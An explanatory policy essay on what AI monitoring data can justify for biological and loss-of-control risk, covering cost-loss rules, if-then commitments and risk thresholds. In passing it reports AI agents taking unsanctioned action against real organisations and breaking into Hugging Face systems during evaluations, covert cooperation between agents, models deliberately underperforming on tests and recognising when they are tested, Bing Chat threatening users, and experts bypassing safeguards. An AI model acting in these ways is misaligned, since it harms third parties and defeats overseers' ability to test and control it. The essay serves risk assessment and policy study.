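# Early-warning indicators for biological and loss-of-control risk from AI: what monitoring data can justify

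## What monitoring reports measure and what they are asked to justify

Since 2023, governments, research institutes and AI companies have tested the most capable AI models for skills that could do serious damage, and some now publish results periodically. A monitoring report is a recurring publication that tracks the capabilities, safeguards or behaviour of many models over time. The two dangers considered here are biological harm that people could cause with a model's help, and loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, contain or shut down an AI system that acts against their intent. Officials and legislators read monitoring reports to decide whether the findings call for tighter rules, a question that few of the reports are designed to answer.

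Flood warning has the same parts, and they are easier to see. The height of the river at a gauge is an indicator, a measured quantity that people take as a sign of risk. A threshold is the value at which the indicator shows that a stated level of risk has arrived. Here it is four metres, because the flood authority has worked out that the river overflows its bank at that height. A trigger is a rule that ties a crossed threshold to an action by a named body, such as a standing order that obliges the police to clear the low streets once the gauge passes four metres. Any of these can fail while the others work. An accurate gauge is useless on the wrong stretch of river, and a threshold with no order behind it obliges nobody to act. Thresholds are harder to set for AI, because hydrologists can use records of past floods, but nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes to compare test scores with.

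A recent proposal from OpenAI has only some of these parts. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass a set capability limit. The main indicator would be perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, alongside other tests. The proposal has no trigger yet, because it leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. The indicator also has problems. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect the gains that models get from reasoning step by step. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published values, which derive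 from its internal code.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Most indicators come from capability evaluations, which test what a model can do at its best. Scores depend substantially on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and computing budget that testers supply to draw out that performance. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the AI Security Institute, a British government research body, describes how testers spent two weeks improving the instructions and tools around one leading model. The model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points, though the model itself had not changed.

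Propensity is what a model tends to do unprompted. It matters less for biological misuse, except for whether the model refuses, because a human supplies the intent. The important measure for biological misuse is uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with the other tools available to them. Testers measure uplift by giving one group the model and a control group only the internet.

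Loss of control requires a model to have both the ability and the tendency to escape human control. The AI Security Institute's RepliBench benchmark tests the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet, and the best success rates on it rose from under 5 per cent in 2023 to over 60 per cent in 2025. The institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate in the real world, or that it would try to.

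Findings about propensity can also go out of date quickly, because a single new observation can overturn a report that models have never behaved in some way, whereas a capability that testers have seen once stays on the record. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK government's press release for the Trends Report, said that no model in the institute's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. The institute's own wording was narrower. It said it had no evidence yet of models trying, unprompted, to replicate or to underperform on tests deliberately, and it acknowledged that its monitors might miss deliberate underperformance. Seven months later, according to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* of August 2026, agents in one of its cyber evaluations took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122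 runs. The testers had deliberately given those agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters, so the result doesn't show how often such actions happen in ordinary use, but it does mean that the press release's statement no longer holds.

### Who reports, and from what vantage point

Companies give some government testers outside access to their models. The British institute tests versions of a model through an interface, sometimes before release and sometimes with different safeguards from the public version. It can therefore compare models across companies, which no single developer can do. Much of this work isn't public. Before December 2025, the institute mainly shared its results within government and with the companies. In the United States, *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House had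 announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI but would not release it. Without access to the framework, legislators can't judge any thresholds it sets.

Scientific syntheses draw on other people's evidence. The best known is the International AI Safety Report, a series chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with a full edition in 2026 and shorter updates between full editions. The report can present conflicting laboratory results together and note where experts disagree, but this breadth comes with a delay, because others must first do the testing and write it up.

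Some independent assessors work inside AI companies, on systems that outsiders can't access. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute described early lessons from attacking the internal monitors that companies use to watch their own agents. This access matters more than it used to. According to Inc. Russia's account of a letter from the institute, companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some. Anyone who tests only released models therefore learns late what the strongest models can do.

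Public indices, at the other extreme, need no special access. Their compilers run or collect standard tests on many models and combine the scores, as the safety organisation Concordia AI does with its risk index. The weakness is that the result depends on which tests are included. When the AI Security Institute estimated how far openly available models lag behind the best closed ones, one index of general ability gave four months and a measure based on task length gave eight. A regulator who wants to know how long a dangerous skill will stay behind a company's safeguards would plan differently depending on which estimate they used.

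Companies publish system cards with new models to report their test results and safeguards. Company staff have more access to the model than anyone else, including the ability to retrain it and read its internal logs. But they are judging their own product, usually against their own frontier safety framework, a policy that sets out which safeguards each capability requires. Each system card covers one release, so a reader looking for a trend has to compare several cards, and the tests may have changed between them.

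### The Frontier AI Trends Report

The British report is unusually open about its limits. The institute had tested more than 30 models since November 2023, and the report focuses on leading language models released between 2022 and October 2025. It covers chemistry and biology, cyber, autonomy, loss of control, safeguards and effects on society.

The methods range from quick and artificial to slow and realistic. The quickest are question sets that a computer marks. Long-form tasks require an answer such as a complete laboratory plan, which graders score against a rubric. Agent tasks put the model in a simulated environment, such as a mock computer network, where it acts on its own. Experts also attack the models' safeguards, and human studies measure uplift or a model's effect on its users. The institute did not apply every method in every domain, and the published results do not draw on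 all of them.

Unless a caption gives another figure, each model attempted each task ten times. Three successes in ten give a task score of 0.3, and the model's overall score is the average across tasks. The error bar is the standard error of the mean, s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the task scores and n is the number of tasks. The published self-replication result rests on 11 tasks. If those task scores had a standard deviation of 0.4 (an invented but plausible figure), the standard error would be 0.4/√11, or about 12 percentage points. The formula treats the tasks as independent draws from a larger pool of similar tasks, so the error bar reflects uncertainty about how the model would do on more tasks like these, but not about whether such tasks resemble the danger.

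The AI Security Institute lists the other limits, which could bias scores in either direction. Test conditions leave out cost, delay and the difficulty of fitting a model into real work, so a good score may overstate what the model would achieve outside the tests. But the testers often could not retrain the models, did not give them the maximum computing budget and did not always build tools to suit them, so the scores may understate what a determined adversary could achieve. Readers can't calculate the net effect of these errors, and there is no standard adjustment for them.

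Two editorial choices limit the report's use for rule-making. The institute names no models or companies because it wants to show trends rather than rank anyone. It also reasonably withholds the details of its high-risk tests, which could help people who want to cause harm. Readers can therefore learn that a model passed an expert baseline in a given month but not which developer should respond, and outside scientists cannot rerun the test.

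The report adds that it should not be read as a forecast, and developments in the year since have supported that warning. Its headline finding on cyber was that the length of tasks models could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. By February 2026, the institute's estimate of the doubling time had dropped to under five months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

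The AI Security Institute promised regular editions, but no second one had appeared by 25 November 2026, according to its list of updates. It has published single-topic pieces instead, including a trends paper on 2 December. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening. These pieces are more current than an annual volume would be, but they make it harder to follow one indicator, measured the same way, from year to year.

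### Four claims between a score and a rule

Suppose a report shows that models now beat experts on a biology test, and someone proposes a new licensing rule on the strength of it. The argument from the one to the other needs four claims:

1. The model can do the task.
2. That ability helps real people to do it, or lets the model act alone, outside the test.
3. Expected harm (the probability of harm multiplied by its size) rises by enough to matter.
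4. The proposed measure would reduce that harm at an acceptable cost.

Capability evaluations often settle the first claim, but they are weaker evidence for the second than they appear, as a cyber result from December 2026 shows. The institute had spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy, its hardest test of the kind. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models broke into it without human help, and that the institute regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling". The simulation had no human defenders, and the models ran without their usual safeguards. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre therefore cautioned against taking the results as proof that AI can reliably compromise any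 hardened organisation today. Both he and the institute are right, because the result sets a minimum for what the models can do but doesn't show how they would fare against a company with active defenders.

Uplift studies partly support the second claim. In one of the institute's studies, non-experts with access to a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol compared with a group that had only the internet. This is evidence about real people, but only about what they can write down. The second claim is even harder to support for loss of control, because it requires the model to succeed in an environment that nobody has simplified for it and to have some tendency to try.

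The third claim depends on how many people would attempt the harm, what else stands in their way and how good the defences are, none of which model tests measure. In its press release, the UK government says explicitly that the Trends Report is neither a prediction nor an assessment of real-world AI risks today.

The same release rules out the fourth claim with the words "not intended to make policy recommendations". The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), published the same day, does not mention recommendations but says the report will "inform policy decisions". The two statements are compatible, but somebody has to supply the third and fourth claims before the evidence can inform policy decisions. The International AI Safety Report won't supply them either, since its *Second Key Update* (2025) carries a notice that the report and its advisory panel endorse no particular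 policy or regulatory approach.

The Trends Report does contain a little evidence for the fourth claim. The institute's experts needed ten minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and over seven hours to get past those of another model released six months later. So safeguards can improve when a company works on them. But the experts still got through every system they tested, and nobody has shown how many hours of attacker effort would justify the burden a rule might impose.

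The uncertainty in these four claims also compounds. If each has an 80 per cent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all four are true is about 41 per cent (0.8⁴). Strong evidence for the first claim can raise that to at most about 51 per cent.

Governments act on such evidence anyway. On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, who quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the institute's leaders "believe, though remain highly uncertain" that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them. This is a statement of the third kind, about harm in the world. It rests on expert judgement, and an outsider could not trace it back to any test score.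 Inc. Russia adds that many of the letter's figures are the developers' internal estimates, and that the institute concedes that shortages of computing power or training data could slow progress.

Burnham responded with a new cabinet committee and a call for a G20 agreement, as set out in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, and the institute is drafting voluntary standards. These steps impose little burden and are easy to reverse if the institute turns out to be wrong, so a highly uncertain judgement may well be enough to support them. A licensing regime or a halt to training would require much more certainty.

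## Weighing a false alarm against a missed warning

A government that acts on uncertain evidence may respond to a danger that doesn't exist (a false alarm), and one that waits may fail to act on a real danger (a miss). Better tests can reduce both errors, but with any given test, a regulator who lowers the score at which a model counts as dangerous will miss fewer dangerous models and flag more safe ones.

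### Five rungs of response

The possible responses form a ladder, from cheap measures at the top of this table to expensive ones at the bottom.

| Rung | Examples | Main costs | Undoing it after a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| More measurement | Extra evaluations, uplift studies, a public testing institute | Public money, testers' time | Stop testing; the results keep their value |
| Disclosure and audit | Registration of large models, incident reports, outside risk assessments | Paperwork, some commercial secrecy | Repeal the duty; published secrets stay published |
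| Required safeguards and access limits | Filters on dangerous requests, checks on users, protection against theft of the model | Engineering work, refusals that hit legitimate users | Relax the filters; users have lost some time |
| Limits on release | A delayed launch, a ban on publishing a model's weights | Lost revenue, lost benefits to users and researchers | Release late, perhaps behind competitors |
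| A halt to training | A pause in building more capable models | Lost progress, idle staff and computers | Resume; nobody gets the lost time back |

An expensive decision isn't always hard to reverse. A month's delay to a release may be expensive, but the government can end it at any time. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, is permanent. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer cannot recall open weights and that users can remove the safeguards more easily. A government that delays publication can still allow it later.

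A legal duty that lapses after a year unless the legislature renews it is easier to undo than the same duty in a permanent statute.

### The cost-loss rule

Weather forecasters have a standard way to compare these mistakes, the cost-loss model, which *Predictability and economic value* traces back to work by Ångström in 1922. Suppose a road authority can spend C on gritting a road. If it doesn't and ice forms, it loses a larger amount L. If the probability of ice is p, the authority loses pL on average by doing nothing and C by gritting, so it should grit whenever p is greater than C/L.

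*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies this to Aesop's shepherd boy. Calling out six villagers for an hour at $10 each costs $60, and a wolf would kill three sheep worth $600 in all. The boy should therefore shout if he thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance of a wolf. Almost 90 per cent of his shouts could then be false alarms and the village would still be better off, so a long record of false alarms does not by itself show that a warning system is bad.

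AI safeguards rarely remove a danger completely, so the rule needs one more term, a, for the share of the loss that a measure averts. A government should act when

p × L × a > C, or equivalently when p > C / (L × a).

In an invented example, 20 of every 1,000 new models are dangerous, so the prior, the probability that a model is dangerous before anyone tests it, is 2 per cent. A test catches 90 per cent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the safe ones, so it flags 18 dangerous models and 98 safe ones. The chance that a flagged model is dangerous is 18 in 116, or about 16 per cent. Most of the alarms are false, even though the test is fairly good, because safe models outnumber dangerous ones by 49 to 1.

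Testers then run a second test on the flagged models. It has the same error rates, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. It flags about 16 of the 18 dangerous models and about 10 of the 98 safe ones, which raises the probability that a model flagged by both tests is dangerous to about 62 per cent.

Suppose a dangerous model would cause a loss of 20 units and a measure would avert 10 of them. If the measure itself causes a loss of 1 unit, as a temporary limit on who can use the model might, it is worthwhile once the probability that the model is dangerous passes 10 per cent. If it causes a loss of 5 units, as a long delay to release might, it is worthwhile only above 50 per cent. One positive result therefore justifies the access limit, and two justify the delay. A regulator could impose the limit straight away and order the second test while it is in force.

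Waiting for the second result before doing anything can be a mistake. Suppose copies of the model spread in the meantime, and the share of the loss that the five-unit measure can avert falls from a half to two-fifths. The probability needed to justify the measure then rises from 50 to 62.5 per cent. Two positive results give a probability of 62.3 per cent, which would have been enough before the copies spread but now falls just short.

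The 62 per cent figure also depends on the tests being independent, and AI evaluations can easily share a flaw. Bengio and colleagues note that many benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, which models can sometimes answer correctly through shortcuts. A model that uses shortcuts on one such test will probably use them on the next. If the second test repeats half of the first test's false alarms instead of a tenth, it flags 49 safe models alongside the 16 dangerous ones, and the probability that a flagged model is dangerous falls to 25 per cent. If it repeats only one in six, the probability is just below 50 per cent, which is still too low to justify the five-unit measure.

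Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) describe a similar error in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. Simple risk models often treat their variables as independent even when they aren't. For example, the later stages of a cyberattack can succeed only if the earlier ones have.

Flaws shared across tests also make negative results less reassuring. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, and that some have deliberately underperformed in experiments. A model that hides an ability whenever it recognises that it is being tested could pass any number of tests. A regulator who wants a second opinion should therefore ask for a different kind of test, such as a human uplift study after a question set, preferably run by a different team.

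### Where the rule falls short

Nobody knows the prior probability of a real AI catastrophe. If experts' estimates ran from 0.2 to 10 per cent, one positive result in the example would raise those estimates to between 2 and 50 per cent. The error rates are also uncertain, because measuring what share of dangerous models a test catches requires models already known to be dangerous.

A regulator can avoid part of this problem by calculating the prior at which a measure breaks even. In the example, that prior is about 1.2 per cent for both the one-unit measure after one positive result and the five-unit measure after two. People who disagree about the exact probability might still agree on whether it is above 1.2 per cent.

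The rule compares average losses, which is a problem when harm is irreversible. In an average, one loss of 20 units counts the same as twenty losses of 1, though a country might recover from all the small losses and never from the large one. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, works out how the best false-alarm rate changes for someone who mainly wants to avoid a very large total loss. In his example, a hazard strikes on average one day in thirty, and protection costs a tenth of the loss. The average loss is lowest when the system raises a false alarm on 8 per cent of the days without the hazard, but extreme losses are lowest at 23 per cent. The gap widens as the hazard becomes rarer.

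Stephenson's result for average losses, however, favours fewer alarms. For extremely rare events, a warning system reduces the average loss only if it issues warnings much less often than the events occur. Alarms about AI catastrophe should therefore be very rare if the aim is to reduce average losses, but not if the aim is to limit the worst case. Choosing between these aims is a value judgement that better tests won't settle. Stephenson's figures also assume a long series of independent events and protection that always works, so they support accepting more false alarms for the sake of safety, but a regulator can't use them to work out how many more.

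The result also depends on whose costs and losses the regulator counts. Bengio and colleagues observe that many AI harms fall on third parties, which weakens companies' incentive to prevent them. Suppose that, in the example, the company would bear 2 of the 20 units of loss and the whole cost of the one-unit measure. The measure would save the company at most 1 unit, so the company would recover its cost only if the model were certain to be dangerous, whereas society should act when the probability of danger reaches 10 per cent. Regulators can act at too low a probability, because they don't bear the losses when a restriction delays research or medicines. A regulator who counts only a fifth of the cost of a five-unit measure will act at 10 per cent when the right threshold is 50 per cent.

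False alarms also lead people to stop listening to warnings, an effect the basic rule omits. Roulston and Smith model this by assuming that more people heed warnings when forecasters set a higher probability threshold for issuing them. In the simplest version of their model, the best threshold is about 58 per cent, even when protection costs almost nothing. Britain's Met Office was then using a similar threshold, 60 per cent, for early warnings of severe weather.

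AI regulators may gain little by waiting for near-certainty to protect their credibility. When events are rare and the public is very intolerant of false alarms, Roulston and Smith find that raising the warning threshold reduces average costs by less than 5 per cent, because forecasts confident enough to pass it hardly ever occur. A binding rule also depends less on trust than a weather warning does, since companies have to obey it whether or not they believe the warning behind it. It still needs a legislature willing to keep it after a few false alarms.

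### The dispute over precaution and evidence

In 2024 a California bill on AI, SB 1047, failed partly over the standard of evidence. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress objected that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and called for rules based on "empirical evidence and science". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote both statements in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* and argue that too high a standard makes the missing evidence harder to obtain.

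Their best argument is that the available evidence is a biased sample. Developers choose what to disclose. After Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers study what they can measure in a laboratory, which excludes most effects on society. A harm without precedent leaves no data until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and engineers discounted the warnings partly because of that record. A lack of evidence of harm may therefore mean only that nobody has looked, or that those who looked have not published.

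Casper and colleagues also show how the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more research to put off regulation. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

Bengio and colleagues add that AI capabilities improve noticeably from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years. A legislature that waits for conclusive evidence before it starts drafting will have its law long after it needed one. They give equal weight to the danger that early action will entrench rules that don't work or do harm, and they call the choice between these risks the "evidence dilemma". People who cite the dilemma as a case for acting early leave out the second risk.

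The historical argument mostly lists warnings that came true, which weakens it. The Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), an opinion piece by the head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA from 2021 to 2025, has the same problem. It compares incidents from the summer of 2026 to the signs that preceded the September 11 attacks, the 2008 financial crisis and the Fukushima meltdown. In one of these incidents, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The piece doesn't count the alarming memos that came to nothing, so it can't show how often such signs deserve a response.

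Its proposal withstands this objection because it requires few resources and no new agency or statute. A weekly council of laboratory leaders and security officials would assess incidents and near misses and report to one White House official, who could order more government testing. Even if nine in ten of the council's worries proved baseless, the country would have lost only some officials' time.

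Casper and colleagues are also selective about which rules should come early. They distinguish process regulation, which governs how developers work, from substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems. In the food industry, requiring a nutrition label is process regulation and banning an ingredient is substantive regulation. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to introduce process rules quickly, because those rules produce the missing information. Their fifteen proposals include registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, all of which belong on the two least burdensome rungs.

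One objection to the list is that it is too burdensome. Casper and colleagues reply that leading developers have already promised to do the most demanding items, but this reply is weaker for smaller companies that have promised nothing. Another objection is that disclosure could lead to stricter rules. They accept that it could, but only if the information persuades policymakers that stricter rules are needed, and it's hard to see why a democracy should try to prevent that.

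Many proposals apply to any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, which is a poor guide to danger. Casper and colleagues reasonably reply that a mistake would give some companies unnecessary paperwork. That defence does not extend to more burdensome measures. If the same proxy decided which models a company could release, a mistake would be far more serious. The proxy is also getting worse because, as Bengio and colleagues explain, developers now improve models by using more computing power when the model answers, which a limit on training doesn't capture.

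#### Paying for evidence first

In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors call for a high standard of evidence wherever "policymakers pursue highly committal policy", as quoted by Casper and colleagues. They also call for research on marginal risk, meaning how much AI adds to the danger from existing tools, and for a blueprint that sets out which policies fit which conditions. A related article, *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, appeared in *Science* in 2025. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) cites that article and proposes that the machine-learning conference take the lead in building agreement.

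The cost-loss rule supports their main point that halting training because of a 16 per cent probability would usually not be worthwhile. Marginal risk is also the right quantity to measure, because restricting a model does not prevent harm that a search engine would have made possible anyway.

Casper and colleagues complain that the milestones in the 2024 essay are too vague for anyone to tell when researchers have met them. They add that five of the seventeen authors had company links that the essay did not list. A later note said that some authors had unlisted affiliations. The links are a reason to read the argument carefully, but they don't refute it. The vagueness is more serious, because a policy of gathering evidence first needs a way to decide when to stop gathering it.

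In the invented example, the five-unit measure isn't worth taking after a single positive result. An independent second test would come back positive about 22 per cent of the time, and acting on that result would save an average of 1.23 units after costs, so the test is worth about 0.28 units. A regulator should buy it if it costs less than that, counting any harm that happens during the wait, and otherwise decide on what is already known. Real figures would be rough, but to estimate them at all, whoever asks for more research would have to name the decision it might change.

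The two camps are closer than their rhetoric suggests on the least and most burdensome measures. Bommasani's group also favours a registry, incident reporting and monitoring, though according to Casper and colleagues it gives regulators no particular role in them. Bommasani and Casper both belonged to the writing group of the 2026 International AI Safety Report. Support for disclosure has since grown. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) backs "transparency and evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" from frontier developers. Bengio and colleagues note that China, the European Union and the United States have begun to introduce such measures, but consider it too early to say how useful they will be. The remaining dispute is mostly about the measures in between, in which a government requires safeguards or limits access before anyone has shown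 that a model is dangerous.

#### Agreeing the rule before the result

In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), Holden Karnofsky proposes that AI developers commit to having stated protections in place if a model has a stated dangerous capability, and to delaying release or further development until they do. His main example of such a capability, which he calls a tripwire, is being able to guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction.

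People can agree on an if-then rule even if they disagree about when, or whether, the capability will arrive. Someone who expects it next year expects the rule to bring strong protections then, while someone who thinks it will never arrive expects little more than testing to be required. A fair rule is also easier to negotiate before anyone knows whose product it will cover. Karnofsky would allow a buffer, so that the protections take effect when tests suggest the capability is near.

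There is some evidence that companies will act on this basis without proof, at least when the measure is moderately burdensome. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons.

Karnofsky concedes that it will probably never be possible to rule out a tripwire capability completely, and people who agree on the rule will still read the same ambiguous test result differently if they have different priors. He also says the method suits sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up from many small incidents.

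Competition is a harder problem. Karnofsky suggests that early voluntary commitments could include an escape clause, which would let a company stop complying if a rival that ignores the rules is about to overtake it. The clause is understandable, but it would release companies from their promises when the race was closest and the promises mattered most. He sees voluntary commitments as a trial run and wants regulation, and probably international coordination, to follow. 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* mentions that he has since joined Anthropic, which gives him an interest here.

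Critics also say that the science is too young to support such rules. A later piece from the Carnegie Endowment (2024) accepts this and compares the commitments to an early version of software, which a company releases and then improves as it finds faults. It warns practitioners not to mistake the commitments for the risk management that mature industries practise.

That warning still applied in 2026. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found no stable scientific consensus and judged that many emerging safety practices conflict with established risk management or may even undermine it. Karnofsky had thought the methods might be ready for formal standards about two years after he wrote, which now looks optimistic. An immature rule can still be better than none when it triggers better safeguards, since a mistake there is fairly easy to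 correct, but it is a weak basis for automatically halting training.

#### Doing without the probabilities

Arvind Narayanan, who also signed the evidence-first essay, and Sayash Kapoor reject the probability estimates that all these calculations start from. In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), as Casper and colleagues quote it, they call estimating the probability of risk from AGI (artificial general intelligence) "not meaningful" because there are no past data to calibrate a prediction against. They conclude that policymakers should not commit themselves based on speculative estimates.

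This is a strong objection. In the example, raising the prior from 0.2 to 10 per cent raised the answer from 2 to 50, and the regulator could not have determined by experiment which prior to use. A large enough imagined loss can also justify almost any measure, however small its probability.

Jackson and colleagues, writing in 2026 after a workshop with 22 experts, concede that the methods nuclear engineers use assume people can list the ways a system might fail, which nobody can do for a general-purpose AI model. They also concede that most work on AI catastrophe remains qualitative. They nonetheless describe methods that estimate risk as a range instead of a single number, with every assumption written down, and others that revise an estimate as test results and incidents come in.

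Writing down the assumptions at least lets a critic find the one that most affects the result. A government that refuses to estimate the probability still has to decide. If it declines a measure that costs one unit and would save 10 if needed, it is acting as though the probability were below 10 per cent. The sceptics are right that this implied figure deserves no more trust than an explicit one. Their argument therefore counts more against expensive measures than against cheap ones, which are worth taking across a much wider range of probabilities.

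Resilience is the policy best suited to this scepticism, because much of it is worth having even if the feared AI disaster never comes. For Bengio and colleagues, it includes stronger critical infrastructure and institutions that can respond to unfamiliar threats. Karnofsky notes that tight enough controls on key materials and DNA synthesis might make a biological weapon infeasible even for someone with expert advice. Such controls would also work against users of open-weight models, whom no company can monitor.

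Resilience also raises the probability of harm needed to justify other measures. If it halves the loss in the example from 20 units to 10, the one-unit access limit is justified only when that probability reaches 20 per cent, instead of 10. Spending on defences therefore somewhat reduces the need to restrict models. The reduction is smaller for loss of control, because resilience depends on people being able to recover, and in a severe loss of control they could not.

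## Deriving a measurable threshold from a level of harm

A regulator can use the cost-loss rule to decide how probable a danger must be before a measure is worthwhile. But testers cannot measure the probability of a catastrophe directly and can only measure how a model performs on a test. Somebody has to work out which result, on which test, corresponds to more harm than society is willing to accept.

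Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, use two kinds of threshold for this. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm, and a capability threshold is the level of ability at which a model needs extra safeguards. Other industries already put numbers on the risk they accept. US aviation regulators want failures that would prevent a safe landing to happen no more than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between two such limits, operators must usually keep adding protection until the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

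AI companies did not appear to have any limits on acceptable risk in 2024. Koessler and colleagues recommend that a company or regulator decide how much risk is acceptable, map the ways a model could lead to harm, and set the capability threshold at the abilities that would push the risk over the limit. Decisions about a particular model would then rest mainly on that threshold, because estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to be the only basis for a release decision.

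Koessler and colleagues also criticise companies for considering mainly whether an ability could lead to a catastrophe and neglecting how likely that is. A threshold set this way can be too strict if, for example, the people who would misuse the model can't access it.

Adding likelihood creates a different problem, because a company that must keep its risk below a set number has a reason to underestimate that risk. Koessler and colleagues concede this. They regard regulators as the most legitimate people to set the limit, since doing so requires value judgements about how to weigh harms against benefits and how much the cost of safeguards should count. But if the company still estimates the risk, it can influence whether it appears to meet the limit, even when someone else sets it.

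### Attempts, chances and harm

For harm that people cause with a model's help, the usual measure is expected harm per year:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success.

AI's contribution is this figure with the model available minus the figure without it. A model can increase any of the three factors by encouraging more people to try, helping more of them succeed or making each success more harmful.

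Capability tests bear most directly on an attack's chance of success, which usually depends on several stages. Suppose an attack has four necessary stages, and the chances of passing each one, once reached, are 0.5, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1. The overall chance of success is the product of these numbers, 0.0025, or 25 in 10,000 attempts.

A model that raises both 0.5s to 0.9 multiplies the overall chance by 3.2, while one that raises just one of the 0.1s to 0.5 multiplies it by 5. Even perfect help with both easier stages could only multiply it by 4. Testers who concentrate on the easier stages, perhaps because they are easier to test, can therefore record a large improvement and miss one that would raise the overall chance more.

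The multiplication is correct only if each number is the chance of passing a stage for attackers who have already passed the earlier ones. Suppose a tenth of attackers are skilled enough to pass both hard stages every time and the rest always fail at both. The average chance of passing each hard stage is still 0.1, but the chance of passing both is also 0.1, ten times the 0.01 obtained by multiplying the averages. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists the difficulty of modelling such dependence among the main obstacles to estimating AI risk. One remedy, proposed in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), is to estimate the chances separately for each type of attacker.

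Anterola and colleagues also correct for stages that an attacker can pass by more than one route. The attacker fails at such a stage only if every route fails, so the chance of passing it is

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃),

where each p is the chance that one route works. Three routes with a chance of 0.1 each give 0.27, so an analyst who counted only one of them would underestimate the overall chance by a factor of 2.7. The formula assumes that the attacker can try every route and that the routes fail for unrelated reasons. If they all require the same missing skill, the true figure is closer to 0.1.

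### From a chance to a test score

A tester still needs to know what result on a test would raise one of these chances by a given amount. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack.
2. Break each scenario into quantities that experts can estimate, such as the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the stages and the damage.
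3. Estimate the risk without AI.
4. Choose indicators, such as test scores, that bear on those quantities.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if a model reached a given score.
6. Combine the estimates into a range for the total harm.

The fifth step links the test to the harm. The organisers pick about five test tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they ask the experts to suppose it is the hardest one a model can solve more than nine times in ten, and to estimate the chance that an attacker with this model would pass a particular stage. Each expert gives a best guess and a plausible range, then revises them after discussion with the others. A computer draws many random combinations from the ranges to show how uncertain the total is.

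This invented example uses the four stages above. Attackers make two attempts a year, and each success kills 1,000 people. Without AI, each attempt has a 0.25% chance of success, so expected harm is 2 × 0.0025 × 1,000, or five deaths a year. That is equivalent to one attack that kills 1,000 people about every 200 years. A government decides that AI must add fewer than ten expected deaths a year. Experts then estimate how a model would change the chance of passing one of the hard stages.

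| Hardest task the model reliably solves | Chance of passing the hard stage | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 5 |
| Task 1 | 0.12 | 6 |
| Task 2 | 0.15 | 7.5 |
| Task 3 | 0.20 | 10 |
| Task 4 | 0.30 | 15 |
| Task 5 | 0.50 | 25 |

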